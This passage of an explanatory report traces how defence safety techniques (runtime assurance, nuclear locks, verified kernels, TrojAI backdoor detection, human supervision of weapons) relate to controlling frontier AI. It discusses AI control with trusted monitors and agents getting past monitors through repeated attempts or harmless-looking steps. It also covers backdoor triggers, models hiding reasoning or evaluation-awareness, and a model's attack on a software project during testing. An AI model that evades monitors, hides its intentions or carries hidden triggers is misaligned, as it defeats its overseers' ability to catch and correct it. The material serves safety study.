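Designers could always assume a wet road. The monitor would then brake at 71 metres on dry days, when 44 would be enough, and drivers would soon look for a way to disconnect it.

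### The F-16 that pulls itself up

Fighter pilots have even less patience with needless interruptions, so the US Air Force's research laboratory, Lockheed Martin and NASA had to take this problem seriously when they jointly developed the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). Flying a controllable aircraft into the ground accounts for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024).

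The pilot is the primary controller here. The system keeps predicting the path the jet would take if it recovered automatically, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up.

In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. As Hobbs and colleagues recount, his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. At about the third shout, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took over and recovered the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

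The designers of the ground-collision avoidance system ranked avoiding collisions third, after doing no harm and not impeding the pilot. The U.S. Air Force accordingly wants the system to activate only when necessary to prevent a ground collision. In a dive that loses 200 metres of height a second, activating one second earlier means activating 200 metres higher, which could spoil an ordinary attack run. Pilots who experience that often enough will turn the system off. The designers therefore make it wait until almost the last moment at which the recovery still works, which requires an accurate model of the aircraft and a good map.

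Auto GCAS, which prevents aircraft from colliding with the ground, had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 aircraft by early December 2026, according to the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli business, cited in the Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Israel is about to install the system on its F-16s, and the US Navy plans to install it on its F/A-18E/Fs and EA-18s, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

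The count comes from the manufacturer and excludes needless activations and crashes the system failed to prevent. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* states that the system can prevent 98% of such crashes, but that is a developer's estimate, not the system's record in service. The individual saves are still unusually good evidence for a safety measure, since an unconscious pilot in a steep dive was very unlikely to recover in time.

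The problem also suits the method. The ground stays where the map shows it, and the safe direction is nearly always up.

### Learned controllers in the X-62A

The US Air Force uses the X-62A, a heavily modified two-seat F-16, to test software that flies the aircraft. In 2023 it took part in the first dogfight between a human pilot and an AI, according to The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Begins Upgrade Program to Expand Autonomy Testing* (2025). DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the programme, which used controllers trained by reinforcement learning. Safety pilots on board could switch the AI off, but DARPA said they never had to during the dogfights. The team also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights. That pace would be hard to justify if the team had to prove every change safe before take-off.

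In April 2026, an AI agent flew the X-62 VISTA aircraft through 27 intercepts of a T-38 jet over eight flights (Ryan, 2026, *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*). The agent steered using live data from an infrared sensor, whereas earlier tests had relied more on simulated targets.

These flights show that learned controllers can fly a fighter under close supervision. They are weaker evidence about runtime assurance, because several safeguards were present at once. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a hazard analysis for another planned flight test, shows the safety pilot's role most clearly. In that test, runtime assurance is meant to prevent collisions between two aircraft, while a safety pilot watches the one that the network flies. If anything happens outside the conditions the planners foresaw, the pilots of both aircraft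 take over and end the test. The safety pilot thus covers cases where the monitor's assumptions fail.

The most direct test of the monitor had a person as the primary controller. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe flights in September 2024 in which a pilot deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. Their system blends the two controllers instead of switching abruptly:

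command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command

The weight λ is close to 0 well inside the recoverable set and rises to 1 at its edge. The backup is a 180-degree turn at constant altitude, which takes the aircraft away from a boundary. In one test, the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then dive through a floor of 18,700 feet, and the system kept the aircraft between them.

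The system passed all 14 test points. Fourteen successes show only that the failure rate is below about 19%, so most of the confidence has to come from the mathematical proof. The proof assumes a simplified aircraft, a point mass flying without wind, for which limiting the commanded g-force is enough to keep the real g-force within bounds. Despite the proof, the measured g-force briefly exceeded the limit by fractions of a g in flight, because the aircraft took time to respond to commands. Engineers can fix this by setting the limit a little lower.

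In *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), a monitor also supervised a neural network, trained by reinforcement learning, in a detailed simulation of the X-62A. Engineers tried at least part of this approach on the real aircraft in April 2026. In a second programme that month, they installed another company's autonomous agent and tested safety rules meant to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users, according to Kohler in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. He does not report how often the rules had to intervene, which would be the most useful number.

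### Who paid for the idea

Military demand contributed more to runtime assurance than to the assurance case. In the mid-1990s Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture at the Software Engineering Institute, a Pentagon-sponsored research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, to upgrade a control system's software while the system was running. In Simplex, the new controller runs alongside an older, trusted one, and a decision module switches back to the trusted controller before the system leaves the region in which that controller can stabilise it. The institute later designed a trusted Simplex controller for landing an F-16 automatically. Hobbs, whose tutorial is now a standard introduction to runtime assurance, works at the Air Force Research Laboratory.

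Defence funding supplied much of the theory and the most convincing demonstration, but keeping a simple backup is an older practice, common to civilian and military engineering. Railways have long used trackside devices that brake a train when its driver passes a danger signal. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Sha, 2001) set out the principle and gave the Boeing 777 as one example, because its backup flight controls drew on the simpler and well-proven 747. Work on automatic ground collision avoidance began in the 1980s, before Simplex existed, so the F-16 system was not an application of it.

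AI safety researchers have developed a method that closely resembles Simplex. In *AI Control* (2023), Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues at the nonprofit Redwood Research used a weaker, trusted model to check code from a stronger model that might be trying to insert hidden flaws. Like Simplex engineers, they assumed the worst about the untrusted component. But a language model that reads code is neither simple nor verified, so their method produces measured catch rates instead of a proof. The resemblance does not show that they borrowed from Simplex.

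### From a flight envelope to an agent's permissions

A flight envelope is the range of speeds, heights and loads within which an aircraft can fly safely. The nearest equivalent for an AI agent is a set of limits on what it may do, such as which files it can open, which tools it can use and how much money it can spend. A program outside the model can enforce these limits without any information about how the model works. Richard and colleagues count such rules among the few things testers might be able to establish about a military agent.

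Some of these limits work as well as a braking rule. Suppose an agent has a budget of £1,000 for renting servers. Each server costs £50 an hour and takes two hours to shut down, so every running server commits the agent to another £100. If s is the amount already spent and n the number of servers running, the recoverable set is

s + 100n ≤ 1,000

An agent with a £1,000 limit has spent £650 and has three servers running. If the monitor shut everything down now, total spending would still reach £950. Starting a fourth server would raise that total to £1,050, so the monitor must block it, even though £350 is still unspent. A monitor that checked only the balance would allow the fourth server and then be unable to shut everything down in time to stay within the limit. The proof holds however clever or hostile the agent is, provided that it cannot alter the monitor's records or rent servers some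 other way.

Most of what people want from an agent is harder for a simple monitor to keep safe. The monitor has to be able to measure whether a state is unsafe. It can measure height above ground, but whether an email leaks a secret depends on what the email means, who reads it and what they already know. DoD's guidebook for developmental testers lists defining the safety boundary, and checking it in real time, as a significant challenge even for vehicles. Agents can also do harm through a series of steps that are each allowed. Claude Mythos 5's attack on a software project in July consisted largely of creating accounts and submitting code, which programmers do every day.

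The monitor also needs a safe fallback. Stopping often works for an agent that is writing a report, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable. One that stops tracking the aircraft near a warship during an attack leaves the crew without that information. Engineers can sometimes build a fallback by having the agent work on a copy, or by holding its messages for an hour before they go out. Both measures slow the work, and neither can undo the effects of a message once somebody has acted on it.

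Finally, the monitor needs a model of the environment to predict whether the fallback will still work. The equations of flight are a good enough model for an F-16, but no equations predict how a maintainer or another company's agents will respond to a persuasive message.

Unlike the terrain an F-16 must avoid, an agent can also make repeated attempts to get past its monitor. If the monitor misses 1% of harmful actions and lets the agent continue after each refusal, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts will get through. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish monitors that return control as soon as the machine is safe again from "latched" ones, which keep control until a stated condition is met. When an agent's refused action could do serious harm, a latch that holds until somebody has reviewed the action seems worth the delay.

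Where these things are missing, developers can fall back on a cruder envelope. If the UK AI Security Institute had cut off internet access, Mythos 5 could not have reached the project, and nobody would have needed to judge what its messages meant. But the test would have been less realistic, and agents in ordinary use are valuable largely because they can reach other systems. Developers face the same problem as the F-16 designers, but with a much less accurate model for judging how late they can intervene.

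### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to build the missing pieces. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, propose that developers of powerful AI systems produce three things:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which defines the effects that people will accept;
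- a verifier, which produces a proof, open to audit, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The proof could show only that, if the world model is right, the probability of breaking the specification is below some small number ε, not that it is zero. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a civil research funder, launched a £59 million programme on this approach in 2024, with Dalrymple as programme director.

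Runtime assurance for an F-16 needs a model of one aircraft and the ground beneath it, whereas the proposal might need a model of chemistry, markets or human behaviour to cover a general-purpose AI system. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), argues that the proposal fails on this requirement. A proof is about symbols, and how well it applies to the physical world depends on how well the model matches that world. Nobody has a model of the human body good enough to prove that a new molecule is harmless, and even a perfect model would need measurements of a particular person's body that nobody can take.

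A better answer to this objection is to make the model deliberately pessimistic, because the difficulty lies in the premises and faster theorem-proving does not fix them. The braking rule does not need the exact friction of the road if it assumes the lowest plausible friction. Similarly, a proof could allow for every outcome that scientists cannot rule out. The drawback is that the system must be more cautious, and if the range of possible outcomes is wide enough, only a system that does nothing will pass.

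Supporters can also start with narrow tasks. Engineers already prove properties of computer chips and some critical software, where people built the environment and know its rules. Controlling a power grid also looks feasible, since physics describes most of its behavior. Advising a headquarters does not look feasible, because the specification would have to define a good decision in war, and the enemy would try to make the world model wrong.

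## Which other techniques came from defence research, and who uses them?

Runtime assurance is not the only control technique that military money helped along. The earliest clear case is a lock.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a coded lock inside a nuclear weapon. Around 1960, allied aircraft in Europe carried American nuclear bombs, and visiting members of Congress noticed how little there was to prevent an unauthorised flight. Engineers at Sandia, a US weapons laboratory, designed a switch that blocks the arming circuit until somebody enters the right code. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered such locks for nuclear weapons assigned to NATO forces. Later versions disable the weapon after a few wrong codes. With a six-digit code and a limit of ten attempts, a thief who guesses would have a one in 100,000 chance of unlocking the weapon.

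The lock could also malfunction and disable the weapon when a president does want to use it, which gave the commands that would fire the weapons a reason to resist it. The best evidence that one of them did comes from Minuteman, the missile that the US Air Force keeps in underground silos. Its safeguard had a similar purpose but was a code on a panel in the launch control centre, not a lock in the warhead. Blair (2015), who had served on a launch crew, quotes the 1973 technical manual's instruction to crews to keep the panel's eight switches at 00000000. The launch checklist had no step for entering a code, and the crews already knew the code, so it could not have stopped them from launching.

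Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, introduced a real lock in 1977, fifteen years after the first Minuteman, apparently to save on staff. It wanted fewer crew members, who would work more shifts, so it planned to let one of the two people on duty sleep. That weakened the rule that two people must watch each other near nuclear weapons. According to the command's own history, which Blair quotes, the command compensated by removing the code from the control centre and sending it to the crew only with a launch order.

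The manuals make it hard to believe the Air Force's statement to Congress that nobody had ever used eight zeros to enable or launch a Minuteman. Offgrid's *Nuclear Knowledge* quotes another specialist who agrees with Blair that the Air Force, and Strategic Air Command in particular, generally resisted technical safeguards. Offgrid is a second-hand source and Blair was a party to the dispute, but the manuals do not depend on anyone's memory. The National Security Agency and US Strategic Command now supply the codes, according to Air Force Global Strike Command.

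Defence engineers invented this technique for their own use. AI companies have a loosely similar rule that two employees must approve access to a model's learned weights. But when Anthropic recommended that rule in 2023, its examples were secure vaults and quality control in manufacturing, so the rule more likely has a civilian origin. A lock also controls only whether a system runs, not what a model does once an authorised person has started it.

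### Proofs about code and about networks

In 2012 DARPA began the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. Researchers had recently shown that they could take over a car through its wireless connections, and military vehicles run on similar networks of small computers. HACMS used formal verification, in which engineers state in logic what a program must do and a proof checker confirms that the code does it for every possible input.

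Proving all the software on a helicopter would have cost far too much, so the teams concentrated on the parts that keep the other programs separate. The most important was seL4, the core of an operating system, with fewer than 10,000 lines of code. Its proof shows that a program in one compartment can read or change another only through permitted channels, so taking over the camera software does not give an attacker control of the other programs.

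Professional attackers then tried to break in. They had the source code for a small quadcopter and found no way to take it over. On Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter, they started with control of one compartment and failed to get out of it in six weeks. However, the proof assumes that the hardware works and that the permitted channels are the right ones, and it does not protect against a jammed satellite signal.

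Researchers at NICTA, a publicly funded Australian centre, finished the main seL4 proof in 2009, so DARPA paid to refine seL4 and demonstrate it convincingly, not to invent it. AI developers also need compartments to hold agents during tests, but they mostly seem to use ordinary virtual machines. A verified kernel would not have prevented the cases in which Anthropic's testers accidentally left their models connected to the internet, because it would have enforced the wrong setting.

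The main obstacle to formal verification has been labour. The seL4 proof, for example, took about 20 person-years. That may be changing, as Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page lists work on language models that make formal verification feasible "at a much larger scale". If it succeeds, AI developers may contribute more to formal verification in defence than they have borrowed from it.

DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme, which began in 2017, tried to extend such proofs to systems that learn. Many neural networks consist of units that pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero, so each unit is in one of two states. Once a solver fixes the state of every unit, the network is a linear function, and the solver can check exactly whether any input produces a forbidden output. A network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, or about 10⁹⁰, but a good solver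 can rule out huge groups of them at once.

Stanford researchers had already done this in 2017 for a collision-avoidance network of that size, with money from the US aviation regulator and Intel. Defence money then improved this civilian technique through Assured Autonomy, which supported better solvers, runtime monitors and assurance cases. One team applied them to a Boeing network that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. Frontier developers do not verify their models this way, partly because of the models' size and partly because nobody can write "does not deceive its user" as a region of output numbers, a problem that a faster solver would not fix.

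### Explanations and deceptive inputs

DARPA's explainable AI programme (2017–2021) started from the problem that analysts cannot tell when to believe a machine's recommendation. One of its methods, RISE, explains an image classifier by hiding parts of a picture with thousands of random masks and recording the classifier's confidence for each one. It then averages the masks, giving more weight to those that left confidence high, to produce a heat map of the regions that mattered.

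More than 12,000 people took part in the programme's user studies, most of them online workers rather than soldiers. They preferred systems that gave explanations, but the explanations improved their performance only when the task was hard enough that they needed help, and the effort of interpreting an explanation could cancel the benefit. Explanations helped most when the AI was wrong, especially in unusual cases, which is when a commander needs them. But whether people like an explanation is a poor guide to whether it works. For example, a heat map centred on a tank's turret looks reassuring even if the classifier is responding to mud on the turret.

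The programme also paid for part of David Bau's work at MIT on what individual units in a network respond to. Bau later helped develop a method for finding where a language model stores a fact and editing it. Interpretability teams at AI developers draw on this published research, which makes it the best example here of defence funding contributing to frontier AI, although researchers elsewhere were already studying the same questions.

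GARD, a DARPA programme that ran from 2019 to 2024, dealt with inputs that an enemy alters to fool a model. Most proposed defences fail once the attacker knows about them, so some researchers want guarantees. In randomised smoothing, the defender adds random noise to many copies of a picture and takes the majority answer. If a share p of all such copies gets the same answer, no change smaller than

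R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the majority. Here σ is the amount of noise, R measures the total change across all pixels, and Φ⁻¹ converts p into standard deviations of a bell curve. With σ at 0.5 and p at 0.9, R is about 0.64 on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1. Turning a single black pixel white is a change of 1.73. The guarantee is real but would not cover a sticker on a vehicle.

Civilian researchers devised smoothing, and Google researchers and colleagues had described deceptive inputs in 2013. GARD's more lasting product was shared testing software, including support for a toolbox that IBM had released before the programme began. Frontier developers face a similar problem with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to act against its safety training. They too have to test against attackers who adapt, but that lesson came more from open academic research than from GARD.

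### TrojAI and its test of planted behaviour

The programme closest to alignment was TrojAI, which was announced in 2019 by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence agencies. These agencies often acquire models that somebody else trained on data they cannot inspect. A hostile supplier could plant a trojan, or backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. TrojAI aimed for software that could "quickly, accurately, and robustly" detect trojans before anyone deployed the model.

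*Trojan Detection Evaluation*, from NIST, the US standards agency that ran the tests, gives a simple example of a trojan attack. An attacker adds a few pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them to the training data and labels them as speed limit signs. The model still recognises ordinary stop signs, so it passes normal tests. In a military example from IARPA (2024), a model separates soldiers from civilians by their clothing, and the trigger appears only when the enemy wants it to.

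The final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes more unusual triggers. Researchers trained a simulated wheeled robot to drive to a green target and avoid a red obstacle. When other moving objects flanked or followed the robot, it drove at the obstacle instead.

NIST and its partners built 19,264 models, ranging from tiny networks to language models with 9 billion parameters, and put trojans in about half of them. In most rounds, teams could practise on a public set of models while NIST kept others secret. Each team submitted a program, which NIST ran on an isolated machine so that people could not inspect the secret models by hand. NIST used a further hidden set to check whether teams had merely tuned their detectors to the test through repeated submissions.

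Detectors gave a probability that each model had a trojan, and NIST at first scored these probabilities by cross-entropy. Giving a clean model a 90% probability of having a trojan led to a penalty of 2.3, and giving it 100% led to an infinite penalty. Teams learned to avoid extreme probabilities, which improved their scores without improving their detectors. NIST later switched to AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect separation.

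### How the detectors worked

One approach, weight analysis, checks a model's weights for statistical oddities without running the model. It is fast, and it works best on small models when the tester has similar trojan-free models for comparison. A large network doing a simple task has a lot of spare capacity that can conceal a trojan.

The more successful approach, trigger inversion, runs the model and works backwards to an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. These are the best scores for this approach in some of the rounds:

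| Round | Models under test | Secret test models | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Image classifiers | 100 | 0.91 |
| March 2021 | Classifiers of opinion in text | 504 | 0.95 |
| August 2022 | Object detectors | 144 | 0.96 |
| July 2023 | Agents in a simple game | 238 | 1.00 |
| February 2024 | Detectors of malicious network traffic | 48 | 0.71 |
| April 2024 | Large language models | 12 | 1.00 |

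A language model has far too many possible triggers to try one by one, so BAIT, developed by a team led by Purdue University, looks for the planted response instead. Training a model to produce a fixed sentence makes each word of that sentence a strong cue for the next, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore tries every item in the model's vocabulary as the first word of a reply to ordinary prompts. It flags the model if the reply continues with nearly the same improbable sentence whatever the prompt. On a wider set of 125 models, most of which the team had made, BAIT averaged an AUC of 0.98, against 0.61 for adaptations of older methods.

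### What a perfect score leaves open

Twelve language models are a very small sample for testing a detector. If six were clean and the detector raised no false alarms on them, that result would rule out only false-alarm rates above about 39%, by the same arithmetic that applies to missile trials.

Half the models in the tests had trojans, but trojans should be much rarer in practice. Suppose a detector catches 90% of trojans and wrongly flags 10% of clean models. Nine in ten of its alarms are correct when half the models have trojans, but fewer than one in 100 are correct when only one model in 1,000 has one. Some false alarms still point to a real fault, because clean models can learn shortcuts, such as expecting a cow wherever there is grass, and an enemy could exploit those too.

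The planted triggers in the language-model round were also unusually reliable, since NIST accepted only trojans that worked more than 95% of the time. When researchers tested the four perfect-scoring detectors on 12 models with weaker triggers, the results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. Weaker triggers can still be useful to an attacker who can try them many times. In an earlier round on question-answering models, however, weaker triggers typically lowered the AUC by less than 0.05.

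NIST warns that a score on its leaderboard applies only to the models in that test. Reese and colleagues found that detectors often overfitted to one round and needed substantial rework to handle a new kind of model. They describe today's large language models as an unsolved security problem, which reflects the state of the art more accurately than the perfect scores do.

Removing a trojan proved harder than finding one, and nobody could guarantee that a repaired model was free of trojans. The programme scored each repair by multiplying the proportional fall in the trigger's success rate by the share of ordinary performance that remained. If a repair cuts the trigger's success from 100% to 20% and accuracy from 90% to 81%, it scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One method scored above 0.9 on image classifiers. On language models, the best score in a leaderboard from late 2024 was 0.52, slightly above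 the 0.45 scored by NIST's example program.

### From planted faults to misalignment

CNAS points out that a sabotaged model and a misaligned one may behave alike, and that many of the same tools apply to both. BAIT, however, relies on the planted response being a fixed sentence. A model that has learned to sabotage its operators when it expects to get away with it would choose different words and actions each time, so BAIT would have no fixed sentence to find.

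Linear probes gave a more promising result. A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations (the numbers inside it as it processes an input) and predicts whether a given behaviour is about to occur. For each trojan in the language-model round, researchers trained a probe at every layer. The best probe had a median AUC of 0.993, and the signal was usually clear by the fourth of 32 layers. But the researchers trained the probes on labelled examples of the trojan in action, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger wouldn't have. The average AUC also fell from 0.998 when the bad response came straight after the trigger in training to 0.865 when it could come anywhere later.

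The programme also looked for what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well until nobody can stop it. Evaluators rewarded simple agents in ways that should have encouraged this behaviour, but the agents didn't develop it, though evaluators could easily train them to do it deliberately. This is weak reassurance because the agents were far simpler than a frontier model.

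Researchers at New York University demonstrated neural-network trojans in 2017, and others had published a trigger-inversion method by 2019. TrojAI therefore extended civilian research, and its main contribution was a large, fair test. Outsiders use TrojAI's models, and *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025), for example, uses them as a benchmark, although Reese and colleagues had hoped for more outside participation.

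There is less sign that frontier developers have borrowed from defence research. Anthropic reported in 2024 that simple probes could detect its own "sleeper agents", but the visible influence is from Anthropic to IARPA, whose report discusses the sleeper-agent experiments at length. Reese and colleagues point out that training a model against its bad behaviour sometimes taught it to recognise its trigger more precisely and so hide the behaviour better, which should worry both defence researchers and frontier developers.

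### Programmes still under way

Three current DARPA programmes cover parts of this work. AIQ (Artificial Intelligence Quantified) seeks mathematics that could guarantee what an AI system can and cannot do across a class of problems, rather than on a list of test questions. SABER is building a red team to attack AI-enabled battlefield systems with a combination of poisoned data, physical disguises, hacking and electronic warfare. ASIMOV is developing benchmarks to measure how ethically difficult a military situation is and how well an autonomous system handles it.

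By early December 2026 there seemed to be no public evaluation of these programmes comparable to TrojAI's final report. The public material is mostly descriptions, contract awards and individual research papers. SABER's detailed findings may well stay secret, since an enemy could use them to defeat American systems. NSPM-11's order to prioritise research on control could bring such work more money, but for now these programmes are evidence of what the Pentagon wants rather than of methods that developers can use.

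### What frontier developers rely on instead

Developers' most widely used method of steering models is training from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to give each answer a score r so that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores 2 points higher, the predicted chance is 88%. Reinforcement learning then trains the main model to produce high-scoring answers. In 2017, OpenAI and DeepMind researchers used company money to apply the method to modern neural networks.

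The US Air Force funded Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton's early work on reinforcement learning, and DARPA helped to fund a University of Texas laboratory that trained agents from human feedback in the 2000s. Those sponsors were paying for machines that learn, so their funding is weak evidence that demand for control produced these methods. Human feedback can also be used to plant a trojan in a model. In one experiment that Reese and colleagues cite, mislabelling about 5% of the comparisons created a trigger that switched off a model's safety training.

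Developers also monitor the reasoning that models write out before they answer, where a model sometimes states that it intends to cheat. This practice grew out of the companies' own work on models that reason in steps. CNAS warns military buyers not to penalise suppliers whose models show bad intentions in this reasoning, because the supplier's easiest response is to train the model to stop writing them down. Penalties meant to increase control could therefore destroy a useful means of oversight.

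Monitoring a model's written reasoning is becoming less effective. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is also harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Anthropic therefore wants to inspect activations directly. Its interpretability team once aimed mainly to explain fully how networks work, but now gives priority to research that could help safety within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) explains a similar change that Google DeepMind's team made a year earlier.

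One of Anthropic's newer tools translates activations into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The more accurate the rebuilt activation, the more information the description must contain. The training does not directly reward true or readable descriptions, so the researchers check important findings by other means. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so.

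The researchers also tested the tool by giving AI investigators a deliberately misaligned model. Investigators with the tool did better than those without it, and sometimes succeeded without access to the model's training data. The test resembles IARPA's TrojAI, but probably by coincidence, since planting a fault to see who finds it is an obvious idea. Anthropic staff developed the tool, and the company now runs monitors based on such methods in production, though Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

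## What has the military learned about people supervising machines?

Most organisations that use AI still depend on a person who watches the system and can stop it, because automatic monitors are not fully reliable. Armed forces have depended on such people for decades, and their accident inquiries reconstruct, sometimes minute by minute, how trained crews came to fire at the wrong aircraft.

### What doctrine has to settle in advance

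Before a crew switches on a weapon, somebody has to decide who may authorise force, what the operator must know, how long they have to intervene, and what the machine does if its communications link fails.

Rules of engagement determine who may authorise force, and can be narrow. In Iraq in 2003, US Patriot air-defence batteries were deployed to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, the batteries had no assigned role against aircraft but could defend themselves against missiles that home on radars.

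The operator needs to know what the machine has detected, which mode it is in and what it will do next. A stop command works only if the operator notices the problem, understands it, decides to act and gets the command through while the weapon can still respond. If a crew has 60 seconds and takes 45 to work out what the screen means, it has 15 left for the other steps.

The Pentagon's original 2012 directive on autonomous weapons included a rule for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms that lose contact. Such a weapon could still finish an attack on a target that an operator had already selected, but it could not select a new one.

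US policy has also long required "positive human control" of automated air defences. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, thinks the requirement has had little effect. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he writes that nobody ever clearly defined the phrase and that officials were satisfied with not much more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

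### Approving a shot and vetoing one

Patriot has two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode, the battery does not fire until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it.

The modes differ most when the operator does nothing. If an operator fails to respond in time on one occasion in ten, a battery in semi-automatic mode fails to engage one real attack in ten. In automatic mode, it fires one in ten of the mistaken shots that an alert operator would have stopped. Ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to work through each engagement, so a crew facing them has good reason to use automatic mode and keep only a veto. That choice is much harder to defend when many friendly aircraft are in the sky.

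Requiring an operator's approval protects people only if the operator sometimes refuses. When an operator presses "yes" out of habit, semi-automatic mode works almost like automatic mode. Hawley goes further and describes any automated system with an inadequately trained crew as fully automated in practice.

Officers supervise their subordinates in a similar way. Under the US Navy's "command by negation", subordinates act on their own judgment and the captain steps in only to stop them. The captain of the cruiser USS Vincennes ran his ship this way in the Persian Gulf in 1988.

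### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655, a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. For the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared the crew's testimony with tapes from the ship's Aegis combat system, which recorded the radar data and the buttons that operators pressed.

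The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off. During the flight, one of the ship's guns jammed, and the ship heeled over in a hard turn at 30 knots to bring another gun to bear. Iranian fighters used the same airfield as the airliner, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack that weekend.

About three minutes after take-off, an operator saw an identification code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, although the airliner was transmitting a civilian code. The operator had selected the aircraft as it left the airfield, but his equipment kept interrogating the area around the airfield because that setting had to be moved by hand and he had not moved it. The code he saw probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. He announced an F-14, and a colleague put that label on the ship's large display.

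| What members of the crew believed | What the investigation established |
|---|---|
| The aircraft used a military code | It used a civilian code throughout |
| It was descending towards the ship | It climbed steadily, to 13,500 feet when the missile hit |
| It had sped up to about 445 knots | It was flying at about 380 knots |
| It was not flying like an airliner | It was inside its assigned air corridor, about three nautical miles from the centre |

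The mistaken report that the aircraft was descending may have mattered most. One crew member kept calling over the internal circuit that it was losing altitude, and was shouting by the end, although his own console showed it climbing. The captain's adviser on air threats had the same altitude reading on his console but passed on the report without checking it. The large display could not show altitude, and the captain was mostly using it to follow the gunboats.

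The captain decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after first hearing of a possible threat. The general in charge of the region judged that the captain really had less than a minute to decide.

Navy medical experts suggested that the crew had experienced "scenario fulfillment", unconsciously distorting new information to fit their belief that they were tracking an F-14. This is plausible, but Fogarty also allowed for a simpler explanation, that the man calling out altitudes had confused them with the range, which was indeed falling.

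Some people doubted the identification or judged the aircraft correctly. One officer in the control room jumped up and said it might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him. The captain of the nearby frigate USS Sides judged that the aircraft was no threat, partly because it would not pass close to his ship and was not emitting fighter radar signals.

A superior's approval added almost no protection. The captain told his task force commander that he intended to shoot at an F-14, and the commander agreed on condition that the ship warn the aircraft first. But the commander had no usable live data link, so he could not check the identification. A second approver, however senior, is a weak safeguard if he knows only what the first one tells him.

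Fogarty recommended no disciplinary action and concluded that the captain had acted prudently on what he was told. But the US military was judging itself, and in 1992 Admiral William Crowe, who had endorsed the findings as chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, acknowledged that the Vincennes had been in Iranian waters, although its crew had claimed otherwise in radio warnings. The verdict on blame therefore deserves more suspicion than the tapes. Fogarty's most striking finding, which counts against the crew, was that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the combat system's data.

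### The Patriot shootdowns

In 2003, Patriot crews made roughly the opposite mistake. On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists several causes. The classification rules covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have, so an ordinary descent could match them. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault its crew did not know about. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. The battery crew had also learned to react quickly, fire early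 and trust the system. If they had waited, the Tornado's changing path would probably have led the computer to reclassify it.

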